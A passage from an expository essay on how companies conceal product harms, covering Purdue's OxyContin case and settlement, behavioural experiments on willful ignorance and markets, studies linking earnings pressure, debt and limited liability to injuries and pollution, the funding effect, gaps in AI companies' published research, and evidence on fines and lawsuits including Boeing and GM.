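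Prosecutors made further allegations about what Purdue knew and did after the harder-to-crush tablets arrived in 2010. A study given to the board found that OxyContin prescriptions from the doctors Purdue had stopped visiting fell by 86% after the change. In June 2011 executives cut a sales forecast from $3.9 billion to $2.8 billion. Government monitoring under the 2007 settlement ended in January 2013, and in May Purdue hired the consulting company to find ways to raise OxyContin revenue. The resulting plan, which the consultants called "Turbocharging the Sales Engine", concentrated visits on the heaviest prescribers. If prosecutors are right, Purdue had learned how much of its revenue depended on abuse and then tried to replace the lost sales through the doctors most likely to supply people who abused the drug.

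The 2007 penalty may have stopped Purdue from claiming that OxyContin was less addictive, since the 2020 plea concerned different offences. But Purdue committed new crimes for almost ten years, for much of that time under a federal integrity agreement. We can't know what it would have done without the penalty, but it is hard to call this successful deterrence.

### Bankruptcy and the Sacklers

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Mulvihill (2026) reports in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* that the lawsuits that named a sum demanded more than $40 trillion in total. This was an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, and Purdue's payments to the Sacklers made it worse. The Justice Department alleged that creditors could recover some of that money as fraudulent transfers, while the family said that nearly half of it had gone to taxes for the business.

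The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy, but they wanted protection from opioid lawsuits in return for contributing to a settlement. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy plan could not give them this protection against people who had not consented to it. Under the revised plan, creditors can keep their right to sue the family if they accept a smaller payment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. More than 99% of the creditors who voted supported the plan.

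In April 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue and called its conduct a "purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". Prosecutors had charged only the company in this case, so no individual received a sentence. The federal government will collect $225 million, under 3% of the amount agreed in 2020. It credited most of the forfeiture against what Purdue is paying states, local governments and tribes, and left the fine as a claim in the bankruptcy.

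The settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, as Redmond (2026) reported in *NJ to get $125M from $7.4B nationwide opioid settlement*. Purdue's business passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which is meant to serve the public. The Sacklers will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years, including $1.5 billion paid at the start, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. Individual victims who can prove they were harmed can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each.

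When lawyers told Arleo that the Sackler family needed 15 years because it had to sell other businesses, she replied, "They'd rather pay it from future money than pay it now." If the Sacklers pay the remaining $5.5 billion in equal yearly instalments, the whole contribution is worth about $4.8 billion today at a 7% discount rate. The family kept more than $5.3 billion of what Purdue paid them between 2008 and 2018, based on their own account of the taxes and not counting what they have earned on it since.

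### Why drug approval did not prevent this

Unlike the makers of leaded petrol, Purdue had to get government approval before selling OxyContin. It submitted trials to the FDA showing that the drug, taken every twelve hours, was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six. It submitted no clinical studies of whether OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse, but the FDA still approved a label suggesting that it was.

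In a review completed with Purdue's help, the FDA's medical reviewer recognized the danger of exaggeration, writing "I would not allow a 'better' claim" and advising care "to limit competitive promotion". Some Purdue staff saw these comments, but the comments did not bind the company.

The agency also had little control over what representatives said in a doctor's office. In December 1995 it questioned Purdue's claim, in a launch advertisement, that the drug produced "fewer peaks and valleys" in the blood than ordinary oxycodone, and suggested that Purdue show both drugs on the graph. Purdue told the agency that it had deleted the claim. Three years later, a pharmacist whom Purdue had hired to train its sales managers showed them a misleading graph and made much the same claim. Some representatives later used similar graphs with doctors.

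After approval, nobody was tracking abuse well enough to catch the problem early. In 2003 GAO could not assess whether rising prescriptions had increased abuse, because the available data were not "reliable, comprehensive, or timely" (quoted by Drug Policy Facts). GAO recommended that the government encourage companies to include abuse-monitoring plans in applications for new drugs of this kind, American Medical News reported in *Guarding against abuse* (2004).

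The triplicate forms seem to have protected people better, even though the states had introduced them long before OxyContin existed. They made every prescription more trouble to write and easier for the state to see, so they did not depend on anyone working out whether Purdue's claims were true. They probably also kept the drug from some patients in severe pain, a harm that Alpert and colleagues did not try to estimate.

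## Experiments: how people in business roles treat known harm

The people who kept selling OxyContin may have been unusually callous, or their jobs may have led fairly ordinary people to act callously. Court records can't show which, because they cover only the people who held those jobs. An experimenter can give other people a similar job and see how they act.

### The Panalba boards

In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, J. Scott Armstrong (1977) reported the decisions of almost 2,000 management students and executives who role-played the board of the drug company Upjohn. The sessions took place in ten countries between 1972 and 1977, and each seven-member board had 45 minutes to decide.

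The directors read that Upjohn's antibiotic Panalba brought in $18 million a year and caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. Competitors sold safer drugs that worked as well and cost about the same. A panel of impartial scientists had unanimously recommended a ban, and the US Food and Drug Administration planned to impose one. The board could:

1. recall Panalba immediately and destroy it;
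2. stop making it but sell the remaining stock;
3. stop promoting it but supply doctors who asked for it;
4. keep marketing it until the ban took effect;
5. keep marketing it and use legal and political means to prevent the ban.

In the basic version, 79% of the 57 boards fought the ban, 21% chose one of the three middle options, and none recalled the drug. Armstrong also described the decision to fight the ban to 71 students, managers and academics who had not played the game. Of these, 97% called it socially irresponsible, and 2% said they would have made it as chairman.

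The case was based on a real one. According to the journalist Morton Mintz, whom Armstrong cites, Upjohn obtained an injunction against the agency and applied political pressure. The company had to withdraw Panalba in the United States in March 1970 but kept selling it abroad. Armstrong asked Upjohn for information to check the facts, but the company refused to answer.

Armstrong then gave boards different descriptions of their duty. Some read that it was to maximise shareholders' returns. Others read that they must consider everyone with a stake in the firm, including customers and employees. In a further version, representatives of consumers, employees, suppliers and the local community sat on the board.

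| Version | Boards | Fought the ban | Middle options | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about duties | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Duty to everyone with a stake | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Seats for affected groups | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Boards given no instructions behaved almost exactly like boards told that their duty was to shareholders, which suggests that participants already saw a director's job that way. Yet when Armstrong asked 268 participants beforehand which role they would adopt as managers, 76% chose serving all stakeholders.

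The boards in the last two rows also saw estimates of what each option would cost shareholders, customers and employees. Armstrong invented these figures to make the conflict obvious. Compared with a recall, fighting the ban saved shareholders $16 million and cost customers $33.8 million. When boards saw the customers' losses but had no instruction to consider them, they fought the ban at least as often as boards that saw only the shareholders' figures. Knowing how much harm they would do changed directors' decisions only when they also thought preventing it was part of their job.

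The basic version somewhat favoured keeping the drug. Three of the seven directors had briefings that favoured Panalba (one had launched it, one owned 20,000 Upjohn shares, and one was a doctor who prescribed it), and none had a briefing that favoured the patients. Giving seats to the affected groups removed two of those three directors, which could explain part of the improvement. But boards with a duty to everyone had the original seven briefings, and they fought the ban almost as rarely as the boards with seats for affected groups.

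Even with the new instructions, most boards did not recall the drug. They mainly moved from fighting the ban to the middle options, all of which left Panalba on sale for a while.

### Choosing not to know

The Panalba directors had the estimated deaths in front of them. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment in 2007 in which people could avoid learning about the harm. One participant chose between two payments for themselves and an anonymous partner:

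| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the partner | $5 each |
| Shared interests | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the partner | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the partner |

When choosers knew that their interests conflicted with their partner's, 74% took option B, giving up a dollar so that their partner could have four more. In the hidden-information version, a coin toss had decided whether their interests conflicted. Choosers knew their own payments but had to click a button to see their partner's. Clicking was free, but 44% didn't do it. When interests did conflict in this version, only 37% chose B.

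Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people stayed ignorant just to avoid the effort of clicking. With 54 students, they replaced the button with two folders, so that finding out and not finding out took equal effort. The experimenters also could not tell who had chosen what. Fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%. In both experiments, everyone who stayed ignorant in the conflicting game took the extra dollar.

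*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. On average, 40% avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid learning the consequences than when they were told them. The underlying rates of altruistic choice were 39% and 55%, according to *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers.

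The fall in the altruistic share matters more than the 40%. A thoroughly selfish person has no reason to click to learn the consequences, since the answer wouldn't change their choice. If only such people had stayed ignorant, the altruistic share would have remained at 55%. So roughly 16 people in 100 would have shared if told the consequences, but kept the money when they did not have to find out.

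Inattention may explain a sizeable part of this ignorance, as Grossman and Hua (2025) accept in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review of this research. Across 14 studies, the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, and experiments in Norway and in some donation settings found no effect. In an experiment by Zachary Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose it actively, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. But when ignorance would not have given them an excuse, people readily overrode the default and looked, which is hard to attribute to inattention.

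If the effect of defaults carries over to companies, safety tests that run unless someone cancels them should find more hazards than tests that someone has to request. Cancelling a test would also leave a record.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Epperson and Gerster's *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* found that not knowing about farming practices led people to eat more intensively farmed meat at university canteens. People who preferred to avoid this information responded strongly when they did see it, but the effect vanished within two weeks.

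### Mice and markets

Becker's theory of crime took people's motives as given, but Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether trading itself makes people more willing to harm others. Their experiment became famous because the harm was real. Participants watched a video of mice being gassed, then decided whether laboratory mice would live or die. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for the ones that participants saved.

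Falk and Szech gave some participants a single choice between €10 and a mouse's life, and 45.9% took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20. They did this for ten rounds, one of which counted, and a mouse died if they agreed in that round. In this market, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

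In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) objected that the single choice resembles ordinary shopping more than the bargaining does, because shoppers usually accept or refuse a fixed price. They also pointed out that about the same share of mice died in both versions, 45.9% in the single choice and 47.7% in the bargaining. Falk and Szech thought the bargaining figure was surprisingly high. They reasoned that if 45.9% of people will accept €10, both members of a random pair will do so only about 21% of the time. Breyer and Weimann replied that someone who would take €5 can make a deal with someone who wants €15, so more than 21% of pairs should agree.

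Their most damaging objection was that the two versions differed in several ways, any of which could have caused the result. People in the market bargained with someone else, shared responsibility with that person and made ten decisions instead of one.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of trading in a market from the effect of repeating the decision. The stake was a donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India, rather than a mouse's life. The table shows how many participants in Zurich were willing to give up the donation for 10 Swiss francs or less.

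| | One decision | Ten decisions, lowest price | Ten decisions, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing a single decision made alone with ten rounds in a market gave almost exactly the gap that Falk and Szech found. But the market made no significant difference when the number of decisions was held constant.

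The lowest-price column exaggerates the effect of repetition because it counts someone who gave in once in ten rounds the same as someone who gave in every time. The median column avoids this problem and still shows an increase. Participants did not become steadily more selfish from round to round. About 60% of those deciding alone ten times changed their price at least once, and they accounted for the whole increase. Bartling and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that a generous choice in one round made people feel entitled to a selfish one in another.

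A company that sells a hazardous product also makes a new decision each time it sets a budget or reviews a warning label. Good intentions most of the time may not be enough if a single bad decision can commit the company for years.

### "Someone else would do it"

In Falk and Szech's pairs, either person could save the mouse by refusing to trade, but most companies have competitors who might sell the same product if the company stopped. When critics blamed McKesson, then the largest American opioid distributor, for the volume of opioids people took, a spokeswoman called this "a misunderstanding of our role as a distributor".

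Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested what happens when nobody can prevent the harm alone. Each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so someone who refused to trade reduced the harm. In another, any trader could supply the whole market, so others could make the trades one person turned down. The share of people who tried to trade for tiny profits rose from 16% in the first market to 83% in the second.

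The researchers also ran the second market with only people of roughly average scruples, and just as much trade took place, so the result wasn't due to a few ruthless traders taking over. When they led participants to believe that more of the others were trading, those participants traded more.

Ziegler and colleagues also found, contrary to Bartling and colleagues, that even one-unit markets made people somewhat less moral after accounting for repetition, so Falk and Szech may have been partly right.

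### Self-serving judgment

The traders in all these markets gave similar answers when asked how socially appropriate the trades were, and on average they thought trading was wrong. The excuse that someone else would make the trade seems to have let them act against their standards without changing those standards.

People can also misjudge the facts in their own favour. Some of Armstrong's directors misread the information about Panalba in ways that made their decision look less harmful. Grossman and Hua cite experiments by Christine Exley and Judd Kessler in which people made self-serving mistakes across a wide range of confusing decisions. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when everyone around them shares it, so people can probably sustain such mistakes more easily in a company than alone.

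It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone sincerely believes a convenient mistake or is lying. The distinction matters in court because fraud requires intent. R.J. Reynolds argued that nobody had shown any individual to be lying. Self-serving judgment makes that argument more plausible for people who read ambiguous evidence favourably, but lends it much less support for a company that kept publicly denying what its own documents acknowledged.

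### From the laboratory to the company

These experiments suggest that a firm can do serious harm without anyone conspiring. A director does what directors are usually expected to do, a manager doesn't order the test, and a salesperson assumes a rival would make the sale anyway. How well this explains real companies depends partly on who took part in the experiments and what was at stake.

Most of the Panalba boards consisted of students, but experience made little difference. Boards from courses where most members were over 30 fought the ban 73% of the time, compared with 81% for younger boards, a gap that was not statistically significant. The data are about fifty years old, and ideas about a company's duties may have changed since. The newer experiments study ignorance and trading rather than board decisions.

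A more serious problem is that no real patients were at risk in the Panalba game. Participants may have acted out their idea of a ruthless drug company, which would also explain why so few people said they would fight the ban themselves. Armstrong noted that the boards made the same decision as Upjohn, but Upjohn is a single case, and he picked it because it was extreme.

Armstrong describes a hospital experiment that is better evidence, because the nurses did not know they were taking part in one. An unknown doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered an unauthorised medicine at twice the dose listed on the box. Of these nurses, 95% gave the medicine, which was really a placebo. When 33 other nurses and student nurses were asked what they would do, 94% said they would refuse. So play-acting alone doesn't explain the gap between what people predict they would do in a role and what they actually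 do.

The other experiments had real but small stakes. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information more when being fair costs them more. If that holds at the scale of a company, managers with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk will be more tempted to avoid information than students with a dollar at risk. But managers also have months to reconsider, and directors have legal duties.

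No one in these experiments was asked to hide or falsify evidence. The regulator already knew about the Panalba deaths, and nobody in the hidden-information game could deceive their partner about a danger. The experiments therefore resemble DuPont's decision to "do the study after we are sued" much more than Takata's falsified reports or the tobacco companies' secret meetings, which required people to deceive or coordinate deliberately.

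The closest evidence on falsification is a 1973 survey, also cited by Armstrong. Respondents considered the case of an engineer fired for refusing to "edit" the results of a product liability survey and for telling the customer the real results. Almost two-thirds said the company should not rehire the engineer.

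## Surveys and statistics: earnings pressure, limited liability and research funding

The directors in the Panalba game were only role-playing. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports an autumn 2003 survey of 401 senior financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, about the companies they worked for.

In one question, the executives said which legal steps their company might take if it was at risk of missing its earnings target near the end of a quarter. They could agree with several options. About 80% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% agreed that it might delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 8% thought it might change its accounting assumptions.

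In another question, the executives considered a project that would return 16% a year when their company's cost of capital was 12%. If the project would leave earnings exactly at the analysts' forecast, they put the chance that their company would go ahead at 80% on average. If it would push earnings 10 cents a share below the forecast, the average fell to 59%, and the proportion who were certain their company would go ahead fell from 45% to 18%.

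The survey's best-known figure, 78%, is the share of respondents who would give up at least a little value for smoother earnings, whether or not the company was about to miss a target.

### What the executives' answers can show

*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, a companion paper by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), describes a prominent company that had enough money for four very valuable long-term projects but started only two, because the chief financial officer was worried about missing the next few quarters' targets. But most of the evidence is what executives said they might do, and only about 10% of those approached replied.

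Graham and colleagues suggest the true figures could be higher, since people don't like admitting that they destroy value. But most of the executives didn't see this as shameful. Of the 20 interviewed, 15 said that every company would or should take such steps, if they were legal and the sacrifice was not too large. The 8% figure for accounting changes is more likely to be an underestimate, because the Enron scandal had recently made such manipulation shameful.

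The survey also gives some reason to doubt that the stock market is the whole problem. In Stein's model, managers sacrifice the future to raise the share price. If that were the main cause, we would expect executives at private companies, which have no publicly traded shares, to be noticeably less willing to cut discretionary spending. But 86% of them said they might do so. The difference from public companies was not statistically significant, though only 46 of the responses came from private companies.

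None of these questions was about safety. The survey put maintenance in the same option as research and advertising, and cutting advertising hurts nobody. Researchers need injury records to find out whether earnings pressure leads to injuries.

### Injuries at firms that just meet their forecasts

eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed its earnings forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Because a small miss can lower the share price this much, a firm that meets its forecast exactly, or beats it by a cent or two, is more likely than others to have strained to reach it.

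Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at firms that met or narrowly beat earnings forecasts with injuries at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. They used data for 2002 to 2011 from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that the sample contained more than 35,000 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 firms.

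OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury at firms that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms. That is one extra injury for every 216 workers. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other differences, the injury rate was still 5 to 15% higher at these firms. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which 80% of the surveyed executives said they might make.

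The main weakness is that firms weren't randomly assigned to the "just met" group. A rush of orders, for example, could both tire out workers and lift earnings to the target. But good or bad business conditions alone don't explain the pattern well, because injuries were lower both at firms that missed their forecasts and at firms that beat them by a wide margin. Some other difference between the groups could still explain the gap. The injury figures also come from employers, so if firms that strain to meet forecasts report a smaller share of their injuries, the true gap is larger.

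### Injuries at firms short of money

A firm may also cut safety spending because it is short of money. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 firms. They mainly compared the same workplaces over time. When a firm's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

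Past debt predicted injuries, but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that the cost of accidents caused the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn that this result is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries, because something else that changed within a firm could have raised both.

They therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some firms had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

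- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In the financial crisis, firms with large debts falling due could not easily replace them.
- Changes in the oil price altered the cash available to other businesses that oil companies owned.

Injuries fell when firms had more cash and rose when they had less. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that extra cash worth about 15% of a firm's assets would cut injuries by 8 or 9%, and that losing the same amount would raise them by about 12%. These figures are extrapolations from smaller changes. The tax holiday gave the affected firms cash worth about 4% of their assets, which by the same estimates cut their injuries by about 2.4%.

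Each of these comparisons has problems. The oil test included only 150 affected workplaces from 19 firms. In the financial crisis test, injuries in the two groups were already following different trends before the crisis, which violates the parallel trends assumption that the OxyContin study relied on. Together, the tests make a stronger case for causation, because a firm's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so a single hidden difference would have to produce the same pattern in all three tests to explain the results.

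These cuts probably hurt the firms as well as their workers. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a firm about $99,000, a figure they advise taking "with a grain of salt". Part of that cost is the higher pay workers want for dangerous jobs. If firms neglect injuries that cost them this much, they have even less reason to spend scarce money on preventing slow harm to outsiders. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2014), whom Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found that firms with more debt were also more likely to recall products, so the problem may extend to customers.

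### Pollution after a Supreme Court ruling

Shavell predicted that firms would take less care when their possible liabilities exceeded what they could lose. A 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, let researchers test this prediction.

Under the American Superfund law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. If the polluter is a subsidiary that can't pay, the government may pursue its parent company. Before 1998, some regional appeals courts held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the ability to control it, while others used a narrower test. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting site. The ruling gave parents new protection only in regions that had used the broader test.

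In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used this difference as a natural experiment. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, between regions where protection had increased and regions where it had not. Over the next five years, plants in the regions with increased protection released 5 to 9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. An earlier draft, Akey and Appel (2018), put the increase at 10%.

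Other findings make this explanation more convincing. The plants cut back by 15 to 17% on production changes that reduce pollution, but their output and employment showed no detectable change. The extra pollution came mostly from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, where protection from liability matters most to the parent. Investors seem to have understood the benefit, since shares of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

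The biggest threat to this result is that the regions may have differed in other ways after 1998. Comparing plants with the same parent controls for anything that affected the whole company, but not for changes in one region's economy or state laws. The comparison can also mislead if a parent moved waste from a plant in one region to a plant in another, because the gap between them would widen even though total pollution stayed the same. The fall in pollution prevention suggests that moving waste is not the whole explanation.

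### What averages add to the famous cases

Most of the firms in these three studies were not accused of anything, so the results are better evidence about ordinary companies than Takata and Purdue, which attracted attention because they were extreme. The results suggest that financial pressure and legal protection make harm perhaps 5 to 15% more common, without any campaign to deceive the public.

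But an average can't show who knew what. A manager who cut a training budget may never have connected the cut with later injuries. An average of 12% could also mean that every firm became slightly more dangerous or that a few became much more dangerous. We need individual cases to tell. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Federal investigators partly blamed an explicit decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

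By contrast, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found fewer injuries at firms followed by more analysts, especially at firms with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members. This fits Jensen's view that outside pressure disciplines managers. It doesn't necessarily contradict Caskey and Ozel, because analysts could make firms safer in general while also tempting them to cut corners when they are close to meeting a quarter's forecast. If so, reducing analyst coverage would be a poor way to prevent injuries.

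Studies disagree more directly about debt. Filer and Golbe (2003) found that firms with more debt had *fewer* OSHA safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the earlier sample was small, that it didn't follow the same workplaces over time, and that firms can cut safety in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. Their method is better for measuring injuries, but both findings could be right if indebted firms concentrate on what inspectors check.

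### The funding effect

Industry-funded studies tend to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor, a pattern researchers call the funding effect. Barnes and Bero (1998) found that, in review articles on second-hand smoke, reviewers with ties to the tobacco industry were far more likely to conclude that it was harmless. Differences in article quality did not explain this. Review articles summarise existing research, and reviewers on both sides could read the same studies, so their disagreement can't have come from different experimental results.

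A review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices produced favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies. The usual checks for flaws in a trial's design did not explain the difference.

Neither comparison proves that money changed anyone's mind. The tobacco industry could have hired scientists who already agreed with it, and drug companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect a drug to work. But hiring scientists who already agree misleads readers of the research nearly as much as bribery would, because the sponsor's money makes one opinion look more common than it is.

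A sponsor can also get the results it wants without falsifying any data. It can choose which question to study, as the tobacco companies did when they paid for basic research in genetics and immunology. It can choose a flattering comparison. A new painkiller will look gentler when compared with an excessive dose of an old one, and Kehoe based his "normal" lead levels on people whom modern pollution had already contaminated. It can also decide what to publish, as Purdue did when a supervisor chose not to write up OxyContin's withdrawal symptoms.

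The last method, publishing only favorable results, is especially powerful. Suppose a company runs 20 honest trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of making the drug seem to work. There is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed by luck. If the company publishes only the successes, every published paper may be accurate, but a doctor who reads them all will still wrongly conclude that the drug works. Checking each paper for errors won't help much, but a public list of every trial the company started would.

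### What AI companies study

Research on AI companies has mostly measured the first of these choices, which questions the companies study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. With help from language models, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that arise once a system is in use.

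They concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks, because only 4% of company papers dealt with them. But the figure for universities was 6%, and companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, about 16% compared with 12% for universities. The next table shows the counts divided by each group's total output, where a paper counts as half if half of its authors belong to the group.

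| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
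| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For their size, companies published much less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much on factual and coding errors. This fits Trout's argument that markets discipline firms better over harm to customers, since customers soon notice when a chatbot writes broken code. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion and addiction, and neither published a paper on addiction to AI systems or people forming relationships with them.

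The counts are rough. The search terms for medicine included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could have missed papers that used different words. Strauss and colleagues left out the safety reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with their models, and they could not count companies' unpublished research. Published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind but also at several of the universities. The data end in March 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

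Researchers find different gaps depending on which work they count. Strauss and colleagues think companies concentrate too much on testing and training models before release. Delaney and colleagues looked only at that kind of technical work. Besides the missing research on how AI systems interact, they found no papers on controlling an AI system that its developer can't trust, and only one in which researchers deliberately created a misbehaving model to study it. They expected companies to keep having little incentive to study some of these topics.

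More recent evidence suggests that company funding isn't the only reason for the gaps. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) searched papers from leading AI conferences for work on how AI affects users' minds, such as by causing addiction or the loss of skills. They found 10 such papers among about 18,000 from 2025. They also found that the technical documents of seven developers gave these risks little attention.

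Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics follow the industry's lead, and that such harms are harder to measure than something like violent content. They acknowledge that these explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions. Researchers can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot will produce a violent story, but measuring whether it weakens someone's memory could take years. The companies also hold the records of how people use their systems, which makes the work harder for outside researchers.

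## Evaluations of laws and other safeguards in older industries

Outside researchers could study these harms more easily if AI companies had to share what they know. Governments have tried compulsory disclosure in older industries, along with fines, lawsuits, duties on directors, approval before sale and protection for whistleblowers. There is good evidence that some of these work, but little evidence for the most familiar ones, lawsuits and fines.

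### Lawsuits and fines

A fine or a damages award makes concealment more expensive if the company thinks someone will catch it. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affect corporate crime. They sorted the results into 40 categories and had enough data to calculate an average effect for 19. Most of the averages pointed towards less crime, but few were statistically significant, and some pointed towards more crime.

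Ten studies that compared companies at a single point in time showed no significant overall effect from punishments such as fines, according to CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department summary of the review. Such comparisons can miss a real effect. Regulators fine the worst offenders, so a company that halves its violations after a fine may still have more of them than one that was never fined. But Simpson and colleagues also found that the least rigorous studies tended to show deterrence, so more rigorous research might not show that fines work either.

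Two years later, members of the same team combined 80 results from 58 studies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and Simpson, 2016) found that only one strategy, "regulatory policy", significantly reduced offending by companies when regulators used it alone. Regulatory policy includes inspections and the resources an agency has, and its results varied between types of study. Combinations of strategies worked more consistently. In the 2014 review, regulatory policy had worked reliably only on individuals, so the averages depend a lot on which studies are included.

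Akey and Appel's natural experiment on pollution suggests that the threat of liability restrains companies, but one on small aircraft suggests that liability can also make accidents more likely. In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that the affected planes became roughly 14% less likely to have an accident. Owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer flew less at night and retired more old planes.

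The manufacturers had already built those planes, so the study can't show whether they designed new ones less carefully. It does suggest that liability works best when the victims can't protect themselves. DuPont's neighbours, for example, had no way to avoid PFOA, whereas a pilot can cancel a night flight.

Victims can wait years for damages even when the harm is obvious. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. In August 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reported that Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the second crash, had heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time. At the 7% discount rate used earlier, a payment seven years after a disaster costs a company about 62% as much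 as an immediate one.

The criminal case was slow too. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached this agreement. A judge rejected the guilty plea the two sides then negotiated. In May 2025 they reached a third deal, which required Boeing to pay the victims' families another $444.5 million. Zurn (2026) recounts these agreements in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The judge disagreed with the department's request to drop the case but granted it in November 2025, according to Wicho (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*.

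Secret settlements also weaken lawsuits, because a company can pay one victim without alerting the rest. General Motors sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, sued the company. Their expert discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number, which made the defect much harder to trace. GM settled the case confidentially in September 2013 and began recalling cars the following February. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Most of those deaths came before the Melton settlement, so it did not cause them, but GM had settled earlier claims over the same cars.

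*Hidden Injustice* (2019), a Reuters investigation, examined 115 of the largest product-liability cases in American federal courts and found that judges had let the parties keep health and safety evidence secret in about half. Some of that secrecy protects real trade secrets or patients' privacy, but a judge could protect both and still release the test results.

### The board's duty of oversight

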